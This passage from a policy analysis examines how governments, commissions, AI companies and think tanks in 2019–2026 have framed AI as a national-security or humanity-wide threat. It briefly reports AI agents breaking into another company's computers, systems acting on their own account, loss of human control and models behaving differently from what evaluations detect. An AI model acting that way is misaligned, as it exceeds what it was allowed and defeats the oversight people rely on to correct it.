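3. *Describing AI this way helps to make it so.* Without a national alarm, governments would be unlikely to build anything like the Project.
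4. *States that treat a shared danger as a national one tend to fail to deal with it.* This is Sears's finding.
5. *Experts can influence which story governments believe.* Scientists helped to get action on the ozone layer and nuclear winter. In the 1940s they lost the argument over atomic energy to people who favored national framing.

The critic also thinks that Aschenbrenner dismisses the alternatives too quickly. He rejects a pause in a few words, arguing that the race with China makes one impossible, but his own forecasts suggest otherwise. If superintelligence costs so much that only a government in fear for its survival would pay for it, then governments without that fear might be content not to build it, since a pause would spare them an enormous expense they had not planned on.

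Aschenbrenner answers that a large lead would give the United States time to be careful. The critic doubts that a government would use the time that way. To get the lead, officials would have to persuade the country that its survival depends on winning, and they would then have to persuade it to relax. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb program had failed. American fears of a "missile gap" during the Cold War showed that a security establishment can believe it is in a race when it is not.

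There is also the risk of war. If other nuclear powers believe that an American superintelligence could defeat their deterrent, they have a reason to attack before it exists. The critic thinks this gives all sides an interest in an agreement, which would be easier to reach than the Baruch Plan because nobody has the weapon yet. That seems too hopeful, because the same fear could just as easily push each side to hurry, and software work is easier to hide than a bomb test.

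The word counts are the least important evidence here because they don't show what a writer is asserting. The quoted sentences establish the first two premises well, but there is a problem with the fourth.

The critic had written that if national framing leads to macrosecuritization failure, it is "definitionally" dangerous. A reader of the critique replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Under Sears's definition, an attempt counts as a failure only when states do too little about the danger, so harm follows once someone has shown that national framing causes failure. But whether it does is the claim in dispute, and the definition does nothing to support it. The critic accepted that the wording was poor and the definition slippery, and added that states might act effectively even when nobody had persuaded them to see a threat to humanity.

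The same reader raised a more practical objection. If governments are unlikely either to pause or to put humanity first, people who worry about AI may do better to talk to national security officials, who at least have influence. The critic answered that the poor odds of a pause or a humanity-first approach don't improve the record of the national security approach, and that testing, technical standards and legal duties for developers don't require any kind of emergency. This is a fair answer, though it leaves open what to do if those measures prove too weak.

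### When a national measure protects everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reject the assumption that national and global security must compete. They start from Buzan and Wæver's point that claims at the two levels support each other when governments agree on what the threat is and what it endangers, but conflict when governments see one another as the threat.

Biological weapons are their clearest example. A government that cares only about its own citizens may fear that terrorists will use AI to make such a weapon. It could require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more strictly. Either step would also make people in other countries safer. Several governments might act out of the same self-interest, since none of them wants private groups to be capable of mass killing.

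A measure can benefit a rival country even when the motive behind it is hostile. The US government could order American companies to guard the weights of their best models so that China cannot copy them. Fewer copies would then reach terrorists and criminals, which would also benefit the Chinese.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think national measures can lead to international ones, because a government can mobilize its own agencies more easily than it can start a negotiation among many states. The United States gave up its biological weapons program partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention only after they decided that the weapons did not serve them. This complicates Sears's account, because a calculation about national security helped produce one of the successes he cites.

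They don't claim that it always turns out so well. A government that puts the nation first is likely to look for military uses of AI. It may spend more and more on the race, take less care and find agreements harder to reach. At the extreme, a state that sees a rival close to a breakthrough might bomb the rival's data centers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in such a race, a danger that policy makers may overlook and that winning would not protect against.

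A useful test of a measure is whether it would still help if the rival copied it. Americans would be safer if China also screened DNA orders, and fewer copies of Chinese models would reach criminals if China also guarded its model weights. But if China matched an American crash program to build superintelligence, the United States would have spent the money without getting further ahead, and both countries would have less time to make the systems safe.

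Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effects of securitization depend less on the referent object than on how people describe the threat and what they do about it. This fits their examples better than a simple choice between nation and humanity. An official might say that AI-made viruses threaten America, or that China threatens America through AI. Both statements name the nation as the referent object, but other governments, including China, can help fight a virus, whereas the second statement excludes China by making it the enemy.

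### Who speaks for humanity

Putting humanity first also has dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears's article of the same name, ask who decides what humanity is and what it needs. People have often used the word to exclude others, as when colonizers classed some peoples as savages who belonged to nature. Treating everyone as one endangered species can also hide that some people cause far more of the danger than others and some suffer far more from it.

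Hobson and Corry worry mainly about power. Sears assumed that the logic of security stays the same when the thing to protect is the whole species rather than a state. They reply that this logic developed alongside sovereign states, secrecy and emergency rule, and that applying it globally may carry those habits over. Somebody would still have to decide when humanity is in danger and how to respond. In practice, they argue, this could be a "global security elite" working within existing hierarchies, whose interests are treated as humanity's.

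They see the same problem in the shift from threats to risks. If governments can take exceptional measures against anything that might one day endanger humanity, they have no obvious stopping point. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", which they read as leading to global surveillance and policing before any crime takes place.

Sears had come to share some of these doubts. Belfield quotes a reflection in which Sears asked who defines humanity "and for what ends" and admitted that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference".

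The United States and China could, for example, agree that only a few licensed laboratories, all in their own territory, may train frontier models, and that inspectors may search computers anywhere else. They could defend this as a way to prevent human extinction, and it might well reduce the risk. But it would also leave India and Brazil permanently dependent on foreign companies for a technology that their economies may need. Hobson and Corry describe a possibility, and give no case in which warnings about extinction have already had this effect. Their argument is best taken as a reason to ask who makes the decisions and whether states without laboratories have a vote.

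Another objection is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, which remained from 233 found in two academic databases after they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit. They report bold claims with little support. Many papers treat AI as a rival to humans, and some make the danger depend on machines becoming conscious, which nobody knows how to test. One author expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Few papers discuss the power of the companies that build AI or the infrastructure it runs on.

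Bareis and his co-authors think this affects politics, because lawmakers debating a machine that might escape human control may neglect how much whole societies depend on a few companies and how AI is used to police vulnerable groups.

Their examples are weaker than their general point. They call a California bill, SB 1047, alarmist because it would have made companies responsible for preventing harm from models "not yet known to exist". But the safety tests, legal liability and oversight board it proposed are ordinary tools of regulation, and would have constrained the companies whose power worries them. They also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to move the existential-risk agenda to the center of American policy, although he has publicly rejected the idea that AI will kill everyone.

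The review's choice of papers limits what it can show. It notes that most of the debate happens outside peer-reviewed journals, and its search covered papers only up to September 2024. Much of the evidence about what frontier models can do is in reports from developers and testing organizations, which such a search mostly leaves out. A poor journal argument about whether machines will fear death therefore doesn't help a regulator judge whether a model can break into a power company's network.

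## How commissions, officials and presidents have made the case

American officials who treat AI as a security matter nearly always put the nation first and name China as the rival, and they usually say that the country's lead is in danger. Two commissions, one president and several of his appointees made this case between 2019 and the end of 2026. Their statements mostly meet the test of the four questions only in part. They claim priority for AI and hint that survival is at stake, but they ask for measures that Congress or an agency could take in an ordinary year.

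### Two commissions and one rival

The members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence drew authority from Congress and from their own careers. Schmidt had run Google, and Work had been deputy secretary of defense. According to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*, they warned in 2021 that the Pentagon had to field AI quickly or risk losing the next big war. Schmidt thought China was only a few years from overtaking the United States, and some on the commission believed it already led in surveillance and facial recognition.

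Work grouped the recommendations under leadership, talent, hardware and investment. The commissioners wanted new technology councils in the White House, more technical experts in government, a two-generation lead in chipmaking and, by 2026, $32 billion a year for AI research. These are ordinary matters for a legislature, despite the urgent language around them.

In a letter published with the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the commission's executive director described a "mission from Congress" to maintain the American advantage in AI. Government departments lent the commission staff, and members of Congress and their aides worked closely with it to speed up the adoption of AI for national security. Unusually, then, the report's main audience had asked for the argument and helped to shape it. When lawmakers later voted for something the commissioners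 wanted, the report may have done little to persuade them, since they had assumed from the start that there was an advantage to protect.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is older and permanent. Congress set it up in 2000, while debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to report each year on what trade with China means for national security. Mike Kuiken, one of its members, said in an interview, *The China Commission's Report*, that Congress wanted it "to keep tabs on both China and the executive branch". A Republican and a Democrat co-chair each hearing. Given its mandate, the commission's members were always likely to describe AI as a contest with China.

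In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), as MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It also wrote that the United States and China were "neck and neck", a phrase quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. But that sentence was about emerging technologies in general, with the leader varying from one to another, so it is weak evidence that China was racing toward AGI.

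The commissioners' case relied heavily on the comparison with the atomic bomb. They asked Congress to set up and fund a program, which breaks no rule, but the Manhattan Project was a secret wartime effort, and mentioning it suggests an emergency without arguing for one. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that one use of the analogy is to make radical proposals respectable enough to discuss, and that this works even when the two technologies differ greatly.

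Her review also contains a reason to doubt the proposal. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that an equally guarded AI program would leak its key ideas too. If he is right, rivals would stay close behind, and the leading team would have little time for safety work.

The Review Commission pressed the point less forcefully a year after making AI the subject of its first recommendation. Its members now urged Congress to fund a quantum technology initiative. They wrote that whoever leads in quantum "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

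The Review Commission's staff paper *Two Loops* (2026) then described a different danger. Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and that take less computing power to run. Factories that use these models produce data that helps build better industrial AI. China might therefore gain an advantage even if limits on its training chips succeed. This claim is more modest than the one about AGI and easier to check, because researchers can count the factories that use the models.

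### The White House finds obstacles at home

President Trump has cast both China and American regulators as opponents in AI. Within days of returning to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order on AI. In July, his administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The White House fact sheet for a later order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), summed up the plan as a call for "examining and removing onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead". The plan mainly asked the federal government to interfere less, though it also told the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

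In December 2025, Trump explicitly linked security to deregulation in an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that American leadership in AI "will promote United States national and economic security and dominance across many domains", and he accused Biden of trying "to paralyze this industry".

In securitization theory's standard examples, a government invokes security to search, detain or censor people. Trump instead invoked it to reduce government restrictions on companies. Both uses fit the same definition, because exempting a company from rules that bind everyone else is also a way of breaking those rules. Trump's order doesn't go that far, though, because he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, where judges can reject the challenges.

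The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on November 24, 2025, is the closest thing to an official answer to the Review Commission. In *Launching the Genesis Mission*, Trump (2025) wrote that America "is in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compared the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order itself was more sober. The Energy Department had to identify government computers that could support the mission, including the national laboratories' supercomputers, and had 120 days to catalog datasets that researchers could use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*. Officials expected better materials, semiconductors and energy technology to benefit national security.

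The president borrowed the commissioners' comparison but left out most of their program. They wanted the Pentagon involved in acquiring AGI, while he gave the Energy Department a project to use AI for science. He also couldn't fund it on the scale implied by the comparison, because only Congress appropriates money.

### "Super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". At the White House the same day, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. Trump justified the new term by citing the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. He told reporters that the word "artificial"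 reminded him of fake news.

The law firm Arnold & Porter advised clients in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that Trump's order alters no statute, puts no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. For now, "super intelligence" means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, which only Congress can enact.

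Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Trump wrote in a post that the job was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Clayton's deputies come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do about them, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

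Clayton described the danger more clearly than the president had. He said the "risk of not being first is high" because coming second would increase the dangers, "particularly from our adversaries", while being first would make the other risks easier to deal with.

At its first meeting in mid-October, the group asked the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, according to the conservative site RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, citing other media, reports that the group's charter also raises the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about break-ins and attempts to get around their safeguards. But officials told *The Wall Street Journal*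 that industry would remain the main manager of risk and that the group would look for better responses under existing powers. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* adds that the group may continue past its deadline or hand its functions to an agency.

The Justice Department followed on November 5, announcing a task force that an internal memorandum had created three weeks earlier. According to the National Law Review, the memorandum says American leadership in AI must be "safeguarded against compromise" and lists foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters as the threats. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an AI case or bring charges. The task force also absorbs a unit that the department set up in January to fight state AI laws, so it will both pursue foreign theft of American AI and sue states for regulating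 AI. It will also advise on ways to promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13. The office's head promised "decisive military superiority across every domain". The Vanguard USA reported that programs, contracts and partnerships continued as before under a new logo and web address. The Marine Corps had already told its staff that the new name did not change the rules on security, privacy and responsible use.

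### Securitizing move, reorganization or branding

The renaming does not count as securitization on any of the four questions. Trump's order describes AI's promise and opportunity, identifies nothing as endangered and contains no request for an exception to any rule. According to Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'*, Trump took up the term to calm the fears that AI company leaders had raised about unchecked development. Trying to make people less afraid of a technology so that nobody restricts it is closer to desecuritization than to securitization, though Wæver would hardly have welcomed this version, since Trump was trying to exclude one of the positions from the bargaining.

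On October 8 Trump used the language of enmity against an odd target, posting that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". He named no penalty and described no threat to anything except his preferred term. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, set the order beside Trump's earlier renamings of a gulf and a lake, and it seems to belong with those more than with security arguments about AI.

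The new term could still have unintended effects. Many of the warnings about extinction concern superintelligence in the older, hypothetical sense. If agencies apply "superintelligence" to spam filters, a federal scientist will have trouble using an official paper to warn about the hypothetical kind. Readers may instead take the word in its older sense and become more alarmed. There is no evidence yet of either effect.

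Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI is a real, though provisional, change. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, noted that the appointment gives Clayton authority over broad domestic technology and economic policy, which is unusual for someone in his post. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that intelligence agencies had also wanted a larger part in evaluating advanced models. On Balzacq's sociological reading, this shift in responsibility matters more than any speech, because an agency whose daily work is foreign threats and secrets may come to see a model mainly as something to steal or guard, and may classify test results that outside scientists would otherwise read.

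Clayton's background, though, is in financial regulation. He once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he has pointed to it and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk. The Force also has instructions to consult consumers, religious organizations and the companies themselves. If intelligence agencies took over the testing of models, or the February report proposed secret duties for developers, that would show that AI policy had moved into the security world. Neither had happened by December.

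Democratic Representative Lori Trahan instead said the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would protect anyone or was a public relations exercise.

### Britain chose the other word

Britain moved toward the language of threat in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023 to test advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would leave aside bias and freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office. Kyle insisted that its work would not otherwise change.

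The announcement came three days after Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Dropping "safety", a word that Trump's officials associated with overregulation, probably helped relations with Washington. (The Commerce Department took the word out of its own institute's name that June, and chose "standards and innovation" instead.)

Kyle changed the institute's remit as well as its name. The narrower remit affects what staff study, and it turned attention to hostile people who might use AI. This was still not a securitization, because he claimed no threat to the country's survival and sought no exceptional powers, and the institute went on testing models with the cooperation of the companies that make them. The new name sounds more like a response to an emergency, but the framing was still risk-based.

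### What a commission can do and what a president can do

A commission can criticize China when a president about to meet Xi Jinping has reasons not to. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on November 18, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The commission wrote that while Beijing managed its relations with Washington, it "continued destabilizing activities aimed at the United States", including AI-enhanced influence campaigns (quoted in Gertz, *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*).

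Commissioners from both parties can also agree on a claim before it becomes associated with one party, and they can repeat it under several presidents. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) wants Congress to use this advantage on AI. Her precedents are the Aspin-Brown Commission, which reviewed American intelligence after the Cold War, and the commission on the September 11 attacks. She argues that in each case the government had been built for a world that no longer existed. The September 11 commissioners recommended a single head for the intelligence agencies, and in 2004 Congress created the post, which Clayton now holds.

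Commissions can only recommend, but a president can quickly reorganize the executive branch and use powers he already has under existing law. The next president can reverse those actions, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's AI order. A president also needs Congress to write a definition into statute or fund a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Congress shows acceptance when it adopts a commission's proposal, but Pentagon staff who change their letterhead on Trump's orders are only obeying him. A better test of the new term is whether people who don't work for him use it. On November 28 he was still complaining that a Fox News host kept saying "artificial", and he claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make his term mandatory.

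Committee chairs in Congress can investigate and write bills, but they need votes to pass them. On November 20, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and one other committee published a report on Chinese AI models. "The United States has seen this movie before," they wrote, referring to Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose telephone equipment small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

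This is a better precedent than an "electronic Pearl Harbor" because it happened and involved the same dependence on a cheap foreign supplier. The chairs' demands fit this precedent. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Their weakest claim is that the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations would miss. That may be true, and researchers take the possibility seriously, but passing a test can never clear a model of the suspicion.

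### Which demands succeeded

| Who asked | For what | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI commission, 2021 | $32 billion a year for AI research by 2026 | Ignored; federal civilian spending stayed far below this |
| AI commission, 2021 | A two-generation lead in chips | Partly adopted; in 2022 Congress subsidized chip factories and the Commerce Department restricted exports to China |
| Review Commission, 2024 | A Manhattan Project-like program for AGI | Ignored by Congress; Trump used the comparison for the Genesis Mission |
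| White House, 2025 | Fewer rules on AI developers | Adopted in federal policy; states still legislate |
| Trump, 2026 | "Super intelligence" in place of "AI" | Adopted by federal agencies; little used elsewhere |
| House committee chairs, 2026 | A ban on Chinese models in federal systems | Undecided; civilian agencies had already excluded DeepSeek |

Demands that cost little and that an existing agency could carry out were the most successful, and restrictions on China did better than large programs at home. It is less clear that the speakers caused these outcomes. Chip companies and the Pentagon also wanted the 2022 measures. *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, a UA.News article citing CNBC, reports that the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using Nvidia chips remotely through data centers in other countries the day before the Review Commission's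 2026 report came out. Members of Congress and the treasury secretary had already been complaining about the practice.

The officials who make the case next may have different priorities. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, has not ruled out a select panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take AI away from their own committees. Clayton's report will go to Trump a few weeks after the new Congress meets.

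## How AI companies, think tanks and campaigners have made the case

Unlike most officials who warn about AI, the companies that build frontier models are warning about their own products. They have also used those warnings to ask the government for help, and have sometimes become the danger that others warn about. In March 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both warned the White House about China. In the spring of 2026, as Mint recounts, the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly briefed bank executives on the hacking risk from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. That July, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a technology start-up.

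### What senators heard

The companies had already made their case to Congress. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, grouping passages from about fifteen hours of testimony by theme. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies build it in the service of American values. She calls the third belief "AI nationalism".

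The belief that nobody can stop AI works against securitization, because a securitizing move needs a remedy as well as a threat. Listeners who think a danger can't be stopped have little reason to approve emergency steps against it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen".

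AI nationalism's remedy was to stay ahead. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia asked senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran DeepMedia AI, cited China as a reason to regulate lightly, because he associated heavier regulation with Beijing's "state-driven approach".

Leach concludes that industry dominated the hearings, but her evidence for this is weak. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as twenty-one. Her list seems to reach ten only if it includes Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, academics with industry ties who are among the companies' best-known critics. She also doesn't report how often each belief came up, and her three themes cover little of what witnesses warned about. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for example, described AI's dangers over the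 near, medium and long term at one hearing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) later borrowed his three-part division to argue for more regulation.

### The letters of March 2025

Early in 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and the White House (2025) later published more than 10,000 comments. The companies' letters are useful to compare because the companies all responded to the same request within days of each other. Most of them mentioned China and the American lead, but they asked for quite different things.

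OpenAI (2025) described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030". Its main evidence was DeepSeek, a Chinese company which had just released R1, a capable model that anyone could download. OpenAI judged R1 "at best on par with several US models", but took it as a sign that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It also warned that the Party could force DeepSeek to alter its models to cause harm, and compared the company with Huawei.

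Most of OpenAI's remedies would have relieved OpenAI of rules:

- *State laws.* OpenAI counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and argued that they would help China, since states can enforce them more easily against American companies. It wanted a voluntary federal partnership whose members would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models.
- *Copyright.* OpenAI wanted to train models on copyrighted works under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. This was "a matter of national security", it wrote, because Chinese developers would use the data anyway, and without fair use "the race for AI is effectively over".
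- *Building and buying.* OpenAI suggested a possible "national security waiver" from federal environmental review for new AI infrastructure, and a temporary waiver of the security approval that cloud software needs before agencies can use it. It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to move data centers to the front of the line for turbines and transformers.

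These requests come closer to the fourth part of a securitizing move, the call to break normal rules, than much of what officials have said. The claim about survival is weaker, because OpenAI wrote that America would lose a race, not that it would cease to exist. OpenAI also kept partly to normal procedure, noting that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress. The copyright passage is the most revealing because it turns a dispute between authors and an AI company over permission and payment into a question of national security, in which the authors' claims have to give way. OpenAI is probably right that Chinese developers won't respect American copyright. But it didn't estimate what paying authors would cost, so it didn't show that payment would lose the race.

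Anthropic (2025) also described a contest with adversaries, and asked the government to treat powerful AI "as a critical national asset". It expected systems that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027. Unlike OpenAI, it used its own product as evidence of danger, saying that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development". It also said that R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malice was obvious, although it did not think R1 was capable enough to be a security threat.

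Anthropic asked the government to build the capacity to test any powerful model, foreign or American. It wrote that companies like itself should have to run such tests if the evidence showed critical risks. It wanted intelligence agencies to make rivals' AI a top priority and to share information about threats with AI laboratories. It also wanted tighter limits on chip sales, including a ban on sending China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall outside the existing controls. Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit a rule from Biden's last days in office that let buyers in a middle tier of countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's more powerful H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Axios (2025) reported that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark planned to make the case for export controls to several congressional committees, including the House China Select Committee.

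Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) was calmer about threats and more critical of rules. Google wrote that America's lead was "not assured", but that policy makers had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks". It supported the aims of Biden's chip rule but objected to the burden on American cloud companies. It also used a security argument against competitors at home. It wrote that some older technology in government systems posed "an unacceptable national security risk" and that agencies should be free to mix suppliers. Google named no company, but it competes with Microsoft for this business.

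Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's claim that open models, which anyone can download, were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". Meta argued that export controls on these models would let Chinese companies set the world's standard. It didn't mention that researchers had used its own open model, Llama, to build applications for the Chinese military.

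| Company | Threat named | Main requests | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | China overtaking the United States by 2030 | Exemption from state laws, fair use, waivers, federal contracts | State legislatures, authors |
| Anthropic | Adversaries, stolen models, biological and cyber weapons | Government testing, tighter chip controls, laboratory security | AI developers, Nvidia, chip buyers abroad |
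| Google | Loss of the American lead | "Balanced" chip controls, one federal framework, fair use | State legislatures, authors |
| Meta | Chinese open models becoming the standard | No export controls on open models | Anyone harmed if hostile users adopt the models |

The same rival was cited as a reason for both tighter and looser controls on chips. Abiri quotes the OpenAI and Google letters as examples of companies using the race to argue against regulation. Both fit that description, but Anthropic's letter fits it less well because it asked for testing that could become compulsory.

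OpenAI had also changed its position. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that the company had been loudly calling for AI laws a year or two earlier. It now offered to let the government test its models in return for protection from state regulation, although it and most of its main competitors had already volunteered for such testing under Biden.

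The request shaped the answers. Trump's order had made "global dominance" the goal of policy, and OpenAI quoted the order above its first paragraph. Just Security described companies, think tanks and civil society groups as offering ways to advance American leadership without stifling innovation. People who rejected that goal had little reason to respond. After the plan came out in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's March letter, but that strict export controls were still needed. The companies may have influenced the plan, or they may have asked for things the administration already wanted.

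### Think tanks and the language of deterrence

Think tanks have less to sell than AI companies, and their work ranges from ordinary policy advice to the most dramatic proposals in the debate. Two of them wrote to the White House about its AI Action Plan. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted to build trust in American AI and "deny advantages to adversaries" (IAPS, *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan*, 2025). The Institute for Progress asked for a fast way to test models for national security risks, along with better export controls, more energy for data centers and support for American open models (IFP (2025)). An agency could do most of this as part of its normal work.

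*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, went much further. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction. Schmidt had chaired the AI commission, and Wang ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts, before he moved to Meta. The paper described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. The paper argued that the great powers already deter one another in this way. It also called for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening the country's economy and armed forces.

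Hendrycks and his co-authors openly presented AI as a matter of national survival, comparing their strategy with the nuclear strategies that nations had once adopted to survive. Sabotaging another country's laboratories in peacetime is also plainly extraordinary. But they argued against a crash program, since a state that starts one invites attack. Their use of national security language to recommend restraint complicates the view that such language always feeds a race. It is doubtful that the deterrence would hold, because rivals would need to detect a project in advance and know which buildings to attack.

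Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organization with long ties to the Pentagon, were more cautious in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). They asked what might happen if AGI arrived and listed five possibilities:

1. A state gains a decisive "wonder weapon".
2. National power shifts more gradually, through economies and armies.
3. People without expertise become able to make weapons of mass destruction.
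4. AI systems begin to act on their own account and threaten people.
5. The pursuit of AGI makes the world less stable, whether or not anyone achieves it.

Only some of the five problems on Mitre and Predd's list involve an enemy. They also stressed how little anyone knows about when AGI will come or what it will look like, whereas physicists in the late 1930s could already see how splitting the atom might lead to a bomb. Mitre and Predd wanted a strategy that would hold up under several futures, which is closer to risk-based framing than to emergency politics. A reader who sees only the list could still take it as five threats, and the uncertainty is the part most easily lost when officials summarize such work.

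### The change of 2026

The companies' public argument changed in 2026. In July, company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and on September 12 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate globally, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

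Eleven days later, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. The Associated Press titled its report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). Mint describes the two companies' September warnings as about "direct risks to humanity" and reports that both chief executives called for regulation and rigorous testing.

The referent object had moved from America's lead to humanity, and the source of the danger from Beijing to the companies' own systems. The remedies remained fairly ordinary, except for coordination on the speed of development. Legislatures can regulate and require testing, and outside evaluators need only the companies' consent. But competitors who agree to hold back a product can violate antitrust law, so a serious agreement might need the government's permission or an exemption.

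The new argument also conflicted with the old one. A government that believes the country is in a race with China has a reason to refuse when its own AI companies ask everyone to slow down. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Trump had made dominance his goal before the companies wrote their 2025 letters, so the letters alone do not explain his position. But they had offered him further reasons to pursue dominance, and OpenAI had described heavy regulation as a gift to Beijing.

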